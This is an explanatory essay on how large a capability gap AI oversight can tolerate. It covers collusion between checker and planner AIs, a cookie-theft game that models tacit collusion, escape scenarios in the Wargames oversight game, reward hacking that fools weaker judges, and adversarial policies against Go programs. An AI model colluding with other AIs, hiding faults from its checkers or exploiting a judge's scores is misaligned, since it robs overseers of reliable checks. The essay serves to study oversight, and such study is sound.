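The example assumes that the model gets better at catching faults as fast as it gets better at hiding them. Another commenter on Garrabrant's post worried about asymmetric games, in which the two sides have different jobs. A model trained to play both sides may improve faster at one of them. Christiano's assumption compares the model with itself one update earlier. If it compares the two versions only at the same job, it doesn't limit the gap between jobs. The commenter thought an assumption that also covered that gap would be too strong to rely on. The first commenter agreed that asymmetric games are the interesting case, and that designers can rarely manage with an assumption as weak as his.

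Suppose each update in the example adds 0.05 points to the model's ability to hide faults but only 0.03 to its ability to catch them. Even if the developer replaces the checker after every update, the checker falls another 0.02 points behind each time. After 20,000 updates the gap is 400 points, and the checker's chance of catching a fault is 9%. If the developer replaces it only every 2,000 updates, the gap is 460 points just before the tenth replacement, and the chance is about 7%. No replacement schedule can fix this. The developer has to train the model more on checking, give the checker more computing time, or hold back the planner. The developer also needs a separate rating for each job to see the problem, as Engels and colleagues used for their Guards and Houdinis.

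Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, reread Garrabrant's post and wrote that he wasn't convinced relative scale was as fundamental as scaling up or scaling down. He saw no reason to expect the parts of a system to generally differ much in power, especially in adversarial training, where both parts learn by the same approach. He still found the question interesting because some proposals might depend on the parts staying close in power.

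Generative adversarial networks are a counterexample to the strongest version of Shimi's view, because one network can outgrow the other. A commenter on the same post observed that machine learning researchers think about relative scale more often than about scaling up, because problems with relative scale are more common today and harder to fix. These cases show that parts trained together can become unequal in capability, but they don't show that large gaps go unnoticed, since a gap that ruins a training run is usually easy to notice.

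Shimi's argument is also weaker for parts that do different kinds of work. In the two-part mind that MIRI describes, an epistemic part that gets too strong could also lead to bad outcomes. His argument hardly applies to the database company, which bought its planner and checker at different times.

### Different aims and collusion

Using a copy of the planner as the checker keeps the two close but creates another problem. If the planner has learned a harmful goal, the copy probably has too, and it may let the planner's faults through on purpose. One solution is to train the checker for a different aim. Christiano has described a planner and a supervisor that are two outputs of the same model and see the same data. Training rewards the planner for plans that people, with AI help, judge to have good consequences, and the supervisor for answers they judge to be accurate.

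Yudkowsky had warned that anyone who doesn't know how to reach a goal safely with one AI shouldn't imagine they can do it with two. Christiano replied on Arbital that developers don't train the whole system for what they really want because they can't turn that into a score. A self-driving car, for example, has parts for vision, control and route planning, each trained for its own objective, and together they drive well without a precise definition of good driving. Christiano also wants to show how people could control AI if they could solve certain hard problems, and showing this usually requires using the solutions several times for different purposes.

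Two parts with different aims might still work together against their designers. Christiano illustrates this with two agents that each get a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns 1 point, but if the other agent interferes, the thief loses 2 points and the other gains 1. If both steal and neither interferes, each earns 1 point a day, while two honest agents earn nothing. The agents might therefore collude, even though the reward for interfering seems enough to prevent theft.

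If the agents meet every day, they can keep this up without any agreement. Suppose one agent breaks the pattern by stealing its own cookie and also stopping the other's theft. It earns 2 points that day instead of 1. If the other agent then stops every later theft, neither can profit from stealing again, so the agent that broke the pattern has given up 1 point a day. Let d be the value of a point tomorrow compared with a point today. Continuing to collude is worth

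1 + d + d² + ... = 1/(1 − d)

This is at least 2 whenever d is at least one half. Agents that care enough about the future will therefore leave each other's thefts alone.

Designers could let the agents meet only once, but the agents might still commit in advance to leaving each other alone. If designers prevent that, the agents might communicate, read each other's reasoning or predict it by simulation. Christiano compares depending on such restrictions to relying on an AI that wants a cookie but can't quite jump high enough to get it. The omnipotence test would reject this kind of design.

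Collusion is a separate problem from a capability gap. The two cookie thieves are already equally capable, and matching them more closely might even help them collude, since an agent can predict a close copy of itself more easily than a stranger. A checker well within its tolerance can therefore still fail if it has a reason to let faults through. A test with planted faults may not reveal this, because the checker could report the planted ones and ignore the planner's own.

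Christiano isn't convinced that collusion rules out such designs, because it requires an agent to give up some reward now in order to influence what happens later. The most common training method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly makes a small change to the model that improves its score on the case in front of it. For a certain class of well-behaved problems, called convex, there is a mathematical guarantee:

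total loss of the trained model ≤ total loss of any fixed alternative + regret

Loss measures how badly a model did on the cases that came up. Regret grows more slowly than the number of cases. If it grew as the square root, for example, it would be 100 after 10,000 cases, or 0.01 per case. In the cookie example, if a model that stopped the theft would have scored better on those same cases, training moves towards stopping it, even if this means fewer cookies later. The method gives the checker no credit for being lenient in the hope of a later favor.

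The guarantee does not cover neural networks, because training them is not a convex problem. Christiano accepts that training could then produce a model that runs its own search and colludes. He sees little reason to think this plausible, but says that if it happened, developers would probably be unable to control the model's aims at all. He also limits the argument to agents that are rewarded for each action separately during training. He would not rely on several agents with conflicting long-term goals to check each other, especially if they could influence the design of the system.

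Within those limits, designers can make collusion harder by dividing decisions among many agents that each optimize only for their next reward, which makes long-term bargains difficult. They can also give two agents nearly opposite aims, so that few outcomes satisfy both aims, or look for situations in which agents collude and train them not to. Christiano thinks these measures offer enough hope to continue the research, but not enough to stop worrying about collusion.

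### Many AIs checking one another

Eric Drexler, who researches the safe use of very capable AI, proposes having several such systems check each other's work. If no AI is much more capable than the rest, each one's plans must pass review by others that can understand them. Arbital credits Drexler with recently raising most of the same measures against collusion.

Adding checkers helps only if they differ. If 20 checkers each have an independent 36% chance of catching a fault, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.64²⁰, or 99.99%. If all 20 have the same blind spots, the chance is still 36%, and if they all agree to keep quiet, the chance that any of them reports the fault is zero.

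Christiano roughly calculated how much a small disadvantage would matter in a contest between two AI projects where the more productive one takes over the world. If luck typically changes a project's productivity by a factor of two, a project that is 5% less productive still has about a 48% chance of winning. The disadvantage matters more if luck averages out over time or more projects compete. This suggests that rivals don't have to be exactly equal for each to have a fair chance. But in his model one project ends up with all the power, so an even start does not guarantee a lasting balance.

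The main objection to Drexler's proposal is that the AIs may prefer to cooperate with each other. Suppose people set up 20 superintelligent systems so that each gains by reporting the others. If all 20 would be better off staying silent, they could decide to do so, without needing a brilliant strategy that the designers had failed to foresee.

Drexler replied that the objection was not an argument against his proposal, and pointed out that Christiano had asked critics to state their assumptions. The objection assumes that the AIs have goals they can all advance by cooperating, and that each can count on the others to do so. Systems that aim only to complete their current task may have no such goals. It is an open question whether training reliably produces such systems, and the same question limits Christiano's argument about gradient descent.

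Even if the AIs were equally capable, there would still be a gap between them and the people they work for. If one AI reports a fault in another's plan and the other denies it, a human judge has to decide which to believe. Christiano proposes giving the judge AI help, but then the judge has to be able to trust the helper.

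## How much gap a check can bear

The objector in the 2016 comments thought designers could say "relatively precisely" how small a gap has to be. Designers can measure this limit for one pair of systems by planting faults, but a developer would rather know it before pairing next year's planner with this year's checker. In April 2025, Engels and colleagues tried to find a rule for predicting it from the two models' general ability.

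### From general ability to skill at checking

The rule has three phases. Below some minimum of general ability, a model cannot do the task at all, and becoming slightly more capable doesn't help. Above the minimum, its rating at the task rises in a straight line. Once it performs as well as the task allows, the rating levels off. In the middle phase,

task rating = E₁ + m(g − g₁)

Here g is the model's general rating, g₁ is the minimum, E₁ is the task rating at that minimum, and m is the slope. If m is 2, raising the general rating by 100 points raises the task rating by 200.

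The first test of the rule used a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs played each other. The ratings were flat for the weakest models, rose for those in the middle, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy, with some deviations at the lower end.

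If this rule is right, general points alone are not enough to state how large a gap a check can tolerate. Two models that have both reached the upper plateau may be 1,000 general points apart without the gap giving either an advantage. But on a task where the checked system's slope is 2, every 100 general points it gains put the checker another 200 points behind on that task.

### Four oversight games

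Engels and colleagues then fitted these lines for the checkers and the checked systems in four games, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the checked system were 400 general points ahead.

| Game | The checker's job | Effect of more general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden opponent | Both sides improve, checkers faster | 13.5% |
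| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Both sides improve, checked systems faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played simulation | Checkers improve, checked systems stay about level | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, while a player acting at random almost never wins the others. The estimates are also somewhat generous, because they assume that the overseers can split the gap into whatever number of smaller steps works best.

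The slopes differ because the games reward different skills. In Backdoor Code, stronger models more often produced altered programs that worked as intended, but their working programs were no harder to detect. The steep line for the checked systems therefore reflects programming skill more than skill at hiding. In Wargames, strong and weak models tried roughly the same strategies, which may be why the strong ones did not escape more often. In Debate, the authors expected the flat line because the game is adversarial, presumably since a more persuasive debater also faces a more persuasive opponent. Debate results also varied by question set. On one of the four, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

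Where the checked system's line is flat, stronger systems are barely harder to stop than weak ones, so the result depends on how good the checker is and hardly at all on the gap. The checker can still fail most of the time. In Wargames, where the line is flat, oversight succeeds only 9.4% of the time, which implies that the checker starts at least 390 points behind in the game's own ratings.

The 14 models in the study had general ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines well beyond the data. The strongest model was a version of ChatGPT-4o from early 2025, several generations behind the models of late 2026.

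Engels and colleagues list other limitations. The models schemed because a prompt told them to, and a model trained to deceive might scheme better. The hidden faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. A model that describes an escape well in a role-play may be unable to carry one out. Debaters might collude instead of opposing each other. Success rates also fell further when the overseen system was stronger, so a tolerance measured on today's models may be too high for later ones.

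### Splitting one gap into steps

A chain of overseers, each checking the next, can cross a large gap in smaller steps, but every step has to succeed. With both slopes set to 1, the chance that they all do is

p(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n)

G is the gap in general ability between the first checker and the final system, D is the gap between them in the game's own ratings, and n is the number of steps. G − D is the checker's head start, meaning how far ahead it would be in the game against an opponent of equal general ability.

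Suppose G is 400. If D is also 400, the checker has no head start. With one step, p is 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%. With two steps, each succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or 24%, and both succeed 5.8% of the time. If D is 0, the checker has a head start of 400 points. A single step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 57.7% of the time.

| Steps | No head start | Head start of 400 points |
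|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 30.6% |

Smaller steps make each check easier but add more checks that can fail. Without a head start, the checker has only about a 50% chance of success at even a tiny step, so adding steps makes the whole chain less likely to succeed. A head start of 400 points raises the chance at each step, but never above 10/11, or about 91%, and using more than two steps adds more risk than benefit. For the whole chain to succeed 99% of the time, the checker would need a head start of about 1,120 points, even with the best number of steps.

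This is a problem for any plan that relies on small steps alone to keep a check reliable. Christiano's plan also uses a team of copies to make the overseer more capable than the agent at every step. In this model, the team would have to be far more capable than the agent to reach 99%.

The formula becomes misleading when the steps are very small, though, because it treats each check as an independent risk. If a training run has 20,000 updates and a check after each one succeeds 99.99% of the time, the formula gives only a 13.5% chance that all the checks succeed. But one update barely changes the model, so a checker that handled it before the update will very probably handle it afterwards. Engels and colleagues accept that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors either build up or cancel out.

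### Weak judges and stronger models

Researchers have tested debate with weak judges many times, with uneven results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the earlier work. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Much of the benefit disappeared when the judge could see everything, which suggests that the debaters had mainly been passing on information. Zachary Kenton and others (2024) also found smaller gains when they tested weak judges on mathematics, programming and logic.

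In their own experiment, one copy of a strong model proposes a solution, another copy criticises it, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline removes only the critic, so the proposer simply argues for its answer. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Solved alone by each | Gain from adding a critic |
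|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | 7 to 14 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | None detected |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | None detected |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 63% and 13% | 14 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 61% and 29% | 16 points |

The gap in solving ability does not explain these results. The first two pairs both have gaps of about 9 points, but the critic helped in only one of them. It also helped when the gap was 50 points. The successes differed from the failures in whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and whether the judge then checked the criticism for itself. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly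 summarised what the critic had said.

Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they have only five pairs. Their logic puzzles were also much harder than their programming problems, so they cannot fully separate the critic's advantage from other differences in capability. Even after a 14-point improvement, the judge may still not be good enough to rely on.

Debate can help human judges even when it does not help weak AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. Listening to a single expert did not help them. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

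The researchers considered the capability gap largest for the human judges and the small open models. The human judges improved, but one of the small models got much worse, so again the size of the gap does not determine the result. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the AI judges, which started with more correct answers and had less room to improve. The researchers had chosen the human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. When they gave AI judges false beliefs in the same proportion, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 10 points and Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve.

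In the same study, panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. Discussion after the debate raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the seven judges were different models, but it didn't help when they were copies of one model. This supports the earlier point that extra checkers help only if they differ.

The best arrangement can depend on how weak the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two stronger models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing against each other. Compared with ordinary debate, this helped the weakest judge by 6.3% on average but made the stronger judges about 3% to 4% worse. This is probably because a capable judge learns from watching two models argue, while a weak one finds it easier to check a conclusion the models have already reached together.

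### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A weak model can also supervise a strong one by supplying the labels it learns from. In 2023, Collin Burns and others at OpenAI trained a model at the level of GPT-4 only on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2. As *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts, the student did better than its supervisor and recovered a substantial share of the difference between them. Researchers now usually measure this as the performance gap recovered, which *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) also adopts:

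share recovered = (student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is what the student scores after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is very large, but the supervisor in these experiments does not have to detect anything, so the results do not show that supervision tolerates almost any gap. The student already has much of the ability, and the labels mainly show it what the task is. The supervisor's mistakes are also accidental. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), existing theory holds that a student copies the kinds of error it can represent and may filter out the rest. A supervisor's usefulness therefore depends both on how many errors it makes and on whether the student can represent them.

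Smaller gaps still seem to help. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters improved significantly more under a supervisor of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion. The student's own ability matters too. A 7-billion student gained more from a 3-billion supervisor than a 3-billion student did from a 1.5-billion one, even though the size ratio was slightly larger. When the gap is large, training on too many labels can eventually make the student's advantage collapse.

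### Training against a judge

A judge's mistakes do more harm when a model trains on the judge's scores, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates their result as a curve of true quality against K, which measures how far training has moved the model's answers from where they started. Quality at first rises roughly with the square root of K, so quadrupling K roughly doubles the gain, but quality falls once K passes some point K*.

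K* is a kind of tolerance, but it limits the amount of training rather than the capability gap. It must also depend on how many human comparisons the reward model learned from. A developer can't find K* from the reward model's score, because the score keeps rising past K*.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the model in training while keeping the same small reward model. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true quality at almost the same K, and the larger one exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one did. This surprised them, and they note that it contradicts some of their other internal findings.

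More recent work shows that weakening the judge does make things worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon passed it. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the scores the judge gave kept rising. The model exploited an even weaker judge faster.

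They then trained the model to play both solver and critic. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up through many more training steps. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the remaining difference in accuracy. An extra round of debate made up for the weaker judge's lost ability. Developers can therefore help a check tolerate a larger gap by changing how it is set up. They need to do this carefully, since in early trials without a word limit the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time.

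*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two judges that score answers against lists of criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the trained model's score on a separate medical test peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the score was still rising at the last measurement. In medicine, the stronger judge was also wrong about 15% to 21% of the criteria it newly credited, but this share did not grow during training.

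Based on these results, how badly training goes wrong could depend on either the gap between judge and model or the judge's own skill. In most experiments the two change together. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate their effects by training two small models on school mathematics with several different judges.

In one comparison, the relative size of judge and model was not the deciding factor in how soon training fooled the judge. A judge with 3 billion parameters scored a model one-sixth its size, and a judge with 7 billion scored a model with 1.5 billion, a ratio of about 4.7 to 1. Training fooled the smaller judge 3.5 times sooner, despite its larger relative advantage. By the end, it accepted 86% of the wrong answers, compared with 54% for the larger judge.

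These mistakes can be ordinary. In one answer that the larger judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Across all 12 combinations, better judges ended up less deeply fooled, while the link between the gap and how deeply judges were fooled was weak enough to be chance. With so few combinations, though, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. The one smaller judge was fooled about as badly as a larger judge of similar skill, but both accepted nearly everything by the end. The study therefore provides little evidence about a judge that is far behind, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky.

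Even a complete list of a judge's weaknesses would not show when a model will find them during training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) explains that training reinforces a trick only if the model happens to try it and the judge rewards it. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers (about 1 in 9,200) fell into any of the 14 families of tricks the researchers looked for. On hard problems, an answer that uses a successful trick may be the only one in its group to earn any reward, so training can strengthen the trick quickly. A judge may therefore seem reliable for a long stretch of training and fail soon after a trick first succeeds.

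### When the stronger player loses

A program trained against a fixed opponent can beat it despite being much weaker in general. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Their programs won more than 97% of the games by causing KataGo to make serious blunders, without playing Go well themselves. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

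The attackers' 97% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points under the Elo formula. Their play against ordinary opponents would have given them a rating far below KataGo's, so a single rating per player cannot describe both results.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences, including repeated rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the old ones.

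A checker that is much more capable than the system it checks can still fail if something has searched for its particular weaknesses. Such a search can happen in normal operation, without anyone intending an attack, when a model is trained on the scores of a judge that doesn't change.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

When two AI agents bargain for different owners, a capability gap usually costs the weaker agent's owner money gradually instead of causing a sudden failure. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell products such as electronics, vehicles and houses. Their baseline was DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, bargaining with itself. A weaker model paid about 1% to 2% more when it replaced the buyer and received about 7% to 14% less when it replaced the seller.

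The same gap can be tolerable when the weaker agent is buying but not when it is selling. An owner willing to lose up to 3% could have let any of the three weaker models buy, but none of them sell. The comparison covers only the 39 deals that every pair completed, so it omits some of the worst outcomes. Weaker agents also broke their owners' limits more often. Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in nearly 12% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in under 2%. The simulated market may differ from real ones, and the researchers deliberately did little to improve the agents' instructions.

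These models are now old, but a gap still matters in newer ones. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 got a larger share than the weaker GPT-5-mini whether it was buying or selling, largely because it held out for longer. The agents still found efficient deals, so the mismatch mainly affected how they divided the gains. Between models from different companies, the more capable one did not always do better. Patience mattered more than capability, and an owner could perhaps change how patient an agent is with better instructions.

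### What a stated tolerance can cover today

Developers can state a useful tolerance for the capability gap between a known pair of systems on tasks with verifiable answers, such as programming problems with tests or mathematics problems with an answer key. For debate, Elasky and colleagues recommend finding out beforehand whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims.

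A strict tolerance requires many tests. If a checker finds all of 299 planted faults, and those faults are a fair random sample, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of such faults. For a limit of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000. The database company could test its checker on 299 planted faults after each upgrade. But its engineers would have to invent faults as subtle as those the new planner makes, which gets harder as the planner improves.

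If the checked system trains on the checker's scores, the tolerance has to specify both a capability gap and a limit on how much training happens before someone compares the scores with correct answers. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers could make this comparison because they had correct answers and kept them out of training. A developer without correct answers can mistake a falling success rate for progress.

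Research proposals, long-term plans and other open-ended work remain the hardest case. Because this work has no answer key, it is where developers most need AI judges, but nobody can easily measure how often those judges are wrong. The results on code and logic may carry over to it, but Elasky and colleagues did not test this. For systems that deliberately try to get past a check, the game ratings give only rough estimates, which come from prompted role-play among models that are now old.

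The 2016 objector's confidence is reasonable for the first of these cases, but the gap in general ability is a poor measure of the limit. Pairs of systems with the same gap gave different results, and the checker's own skill often mattered at least as much as the gap. A developer who wants to rely on a tolerance has to specify the two systems, the task and the amount of training it applies to, and measure again when any of these changes.

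## How large the gaps are now

A tolerance applies to a particular pair of systems, so the gaps worth measuring are between systems that work with or against each other. In late November 2026, the three leading developers' best models were fairly close in overall capability. There were larger gaps between models from the same developer, and even between two settings of one model.

### The best models of different developers

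Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October. The index combines nine evaluations, and office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score.

| Developer | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
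| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 50 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 32 |

The top score comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and Google's comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Meta's is derived from Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), which put Muse Wonder Full nine points behind Gemini 4 Carbon, then at 59. The last three scores are from October. A few scores rose by a point between October and November, so one-point differences mean little.

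Even the three-point lead at the top depends on the model's effort setting, which customers can raise to have it use more computing on a task. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at maximum effort. At a lower setting it scores 62, level with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Models with similar totals can differ a lot on particular kinds of work. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 overall and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. On research-level physics questions, however, Astra scored 72% and Opus 61%, so if a company used Opus to check Astra's physics, the gap between the two models would be much larger than the gap between their totals. On expert knowledge questions, Opus scored 58% and Astra 50%. Six models each led at least one of the nine evaluations.

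Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows the same pattern. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch researcher Jaeho Lee gave overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra 167 to 164.

The two indices also differ on how far apart these models are. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress. The scores in Tom's Hardware put Fable 5.1 eight points behind GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, which is more than the whole distance between the top three developers. The indices use different tests, so both could be right, but a company choosing a checker could reach opposite conclusions from them.

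A small gap between two models also doesn't make either good enough to check the other. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's index, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private and can monitor or refuse requests. Opponents may use different kinds of model, for example when a bank protects itself with a closed model and a thief uses an open one.

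Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, a gain of that size would take nearly seven months rather than four. Both figures can be right because the best closed score rises in jumps, and the lag in months depends on when a closed model first reached the open model's level.

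For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with 153.5. On the day of Kimi's release, GPT-5.4 Pro was about 6 points ahead of it. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to nearly 8 points.

The lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the measured gap smaller than the real one. The lag also varies by field. On cybersecurity tasks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's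 *Open-weight models* lists a newer cybersecurity estimate of 6 to 7 months, from October, and an estimate of about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

GLM-5.2 was one of the two models in AISI's study. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at release, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. CAISI and the UK's AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks.

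The gap between open models and the leader on the Artificial Analysis index depends heavily on the edition. In version 4.3, the best open model was 3 points behind. In version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind, but Moonshot had not yet released the model's weights, and the best downloadable models were 26 points behind. Much of the change must come from the new tests, which include two on which open models do especially badly.

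The gap between one closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro, measured here on several scales, depends heavily on the choice of test. The win rates in the last three rows follow from the Elo formula.

| Measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, version 5 | 58 | 46 | |
| Expert reasoning and knowledge | 68% | 37% | |
| Scientific research tasks | 59% | 34% | |
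| Hard physics questions | 61% | 45% | |
| Professional work, Elo | 1866 | 1856 | 49% |
| Users' votes on answers, Elo | 1506 | 1482 | 47% |
| Users' votes on web pages, Elo | 1819 | 1683 | 31% |

The professional-work ratings come from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*. The votes come from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), as cited in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on Arena's rankings. Opus and Kimi are too close to separate on professional work, but Opus scores almost twice as high on the expert questions. Kimi had the best score of any model on one of the index's tests, a set of tasks in a computer terminal.

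A weaker model can still do serious harm. PYMNTS reports that in testing, GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A defender with a much better model may find a flaw first, but an attacker with a weaker model can then use the published fix to locate it.

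### Large and small models from the same developer

Developers sell small models because they are cheaper and faster. This makes them attractive as checkers, which often have to read everything another model produces.

In October, Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36 on the Artificial Analysis index, 22 points below Opus 5.5. It is 29 points behind Fable 5.2, which came out later. On the scientific research tasks, Haiku scored 20% and Opus 59%. Meta's cheap Muse Ember also scored 36, about 14 points below Muse Wonder Full.

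Some cheap models are close behind the most capable ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Sol scored 57, only 5 points below Astra, and matched the previous Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

Epoch AI's scores for the GPT-5.4 family, released in March 2026, show similar gaps on Epoch's scale. The full model scored 156.1, the mini version 148.7 and the nano version 146.2. The mini version was 7.4 points behind the full model, almost as far as open-weight models were behind closed ones. The nano version was 9.9 points behind, a gap of more than eight months at the usual pace of progress.

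If the database company used Fable 5.2 to plan and Haiku 5.5 to check, the capability gap between its planner and checker would be larger than if it bought them from two leading developers. Choosing models by price would be enough to create this gap, without an upgrade or a surprising discovery.

### Different models inside one system

Some products combine large and small models. PYMNTS describes Muse Ember as a model for the grunt work while a bigger model plans. According to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most tasks and Haiku 5.5 for the simplest high-volume work, such as classifying and routing requests. In both cases the weaker model assists the stronger one or handles easier work, which is usually harmless. But deciding whether a message or plan looks suspicious is also a classification task, so a customer who applied Anthropic's advice to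 a safety filter would be using the weakest model to check the strongest.

In other systems, the agents may be equally capable. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Fable 5.2 spent eight days building a prototype operating system from an empty folder. It coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (AI agents that carry out parts of a larger task), which wrote, tested and reviewed the code. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* does not say which model the subagents ran on. They would have been as capable as the model coordinating them if they were copies of Fable, but 29 index points behind it if they were copies of Haiku.

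Research papers identify their judges. In the debate experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues, the judges were smaller or weaker than the models they judged, but these experiments don't show which judges developers use to train the models they sell. Customers can't test reward models because they aren't sold as products, and neither of the two indices ranks the ones used to train the current flagships. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the gap between a flagship and the reward model used to train it unless the developer publishes the comparison.

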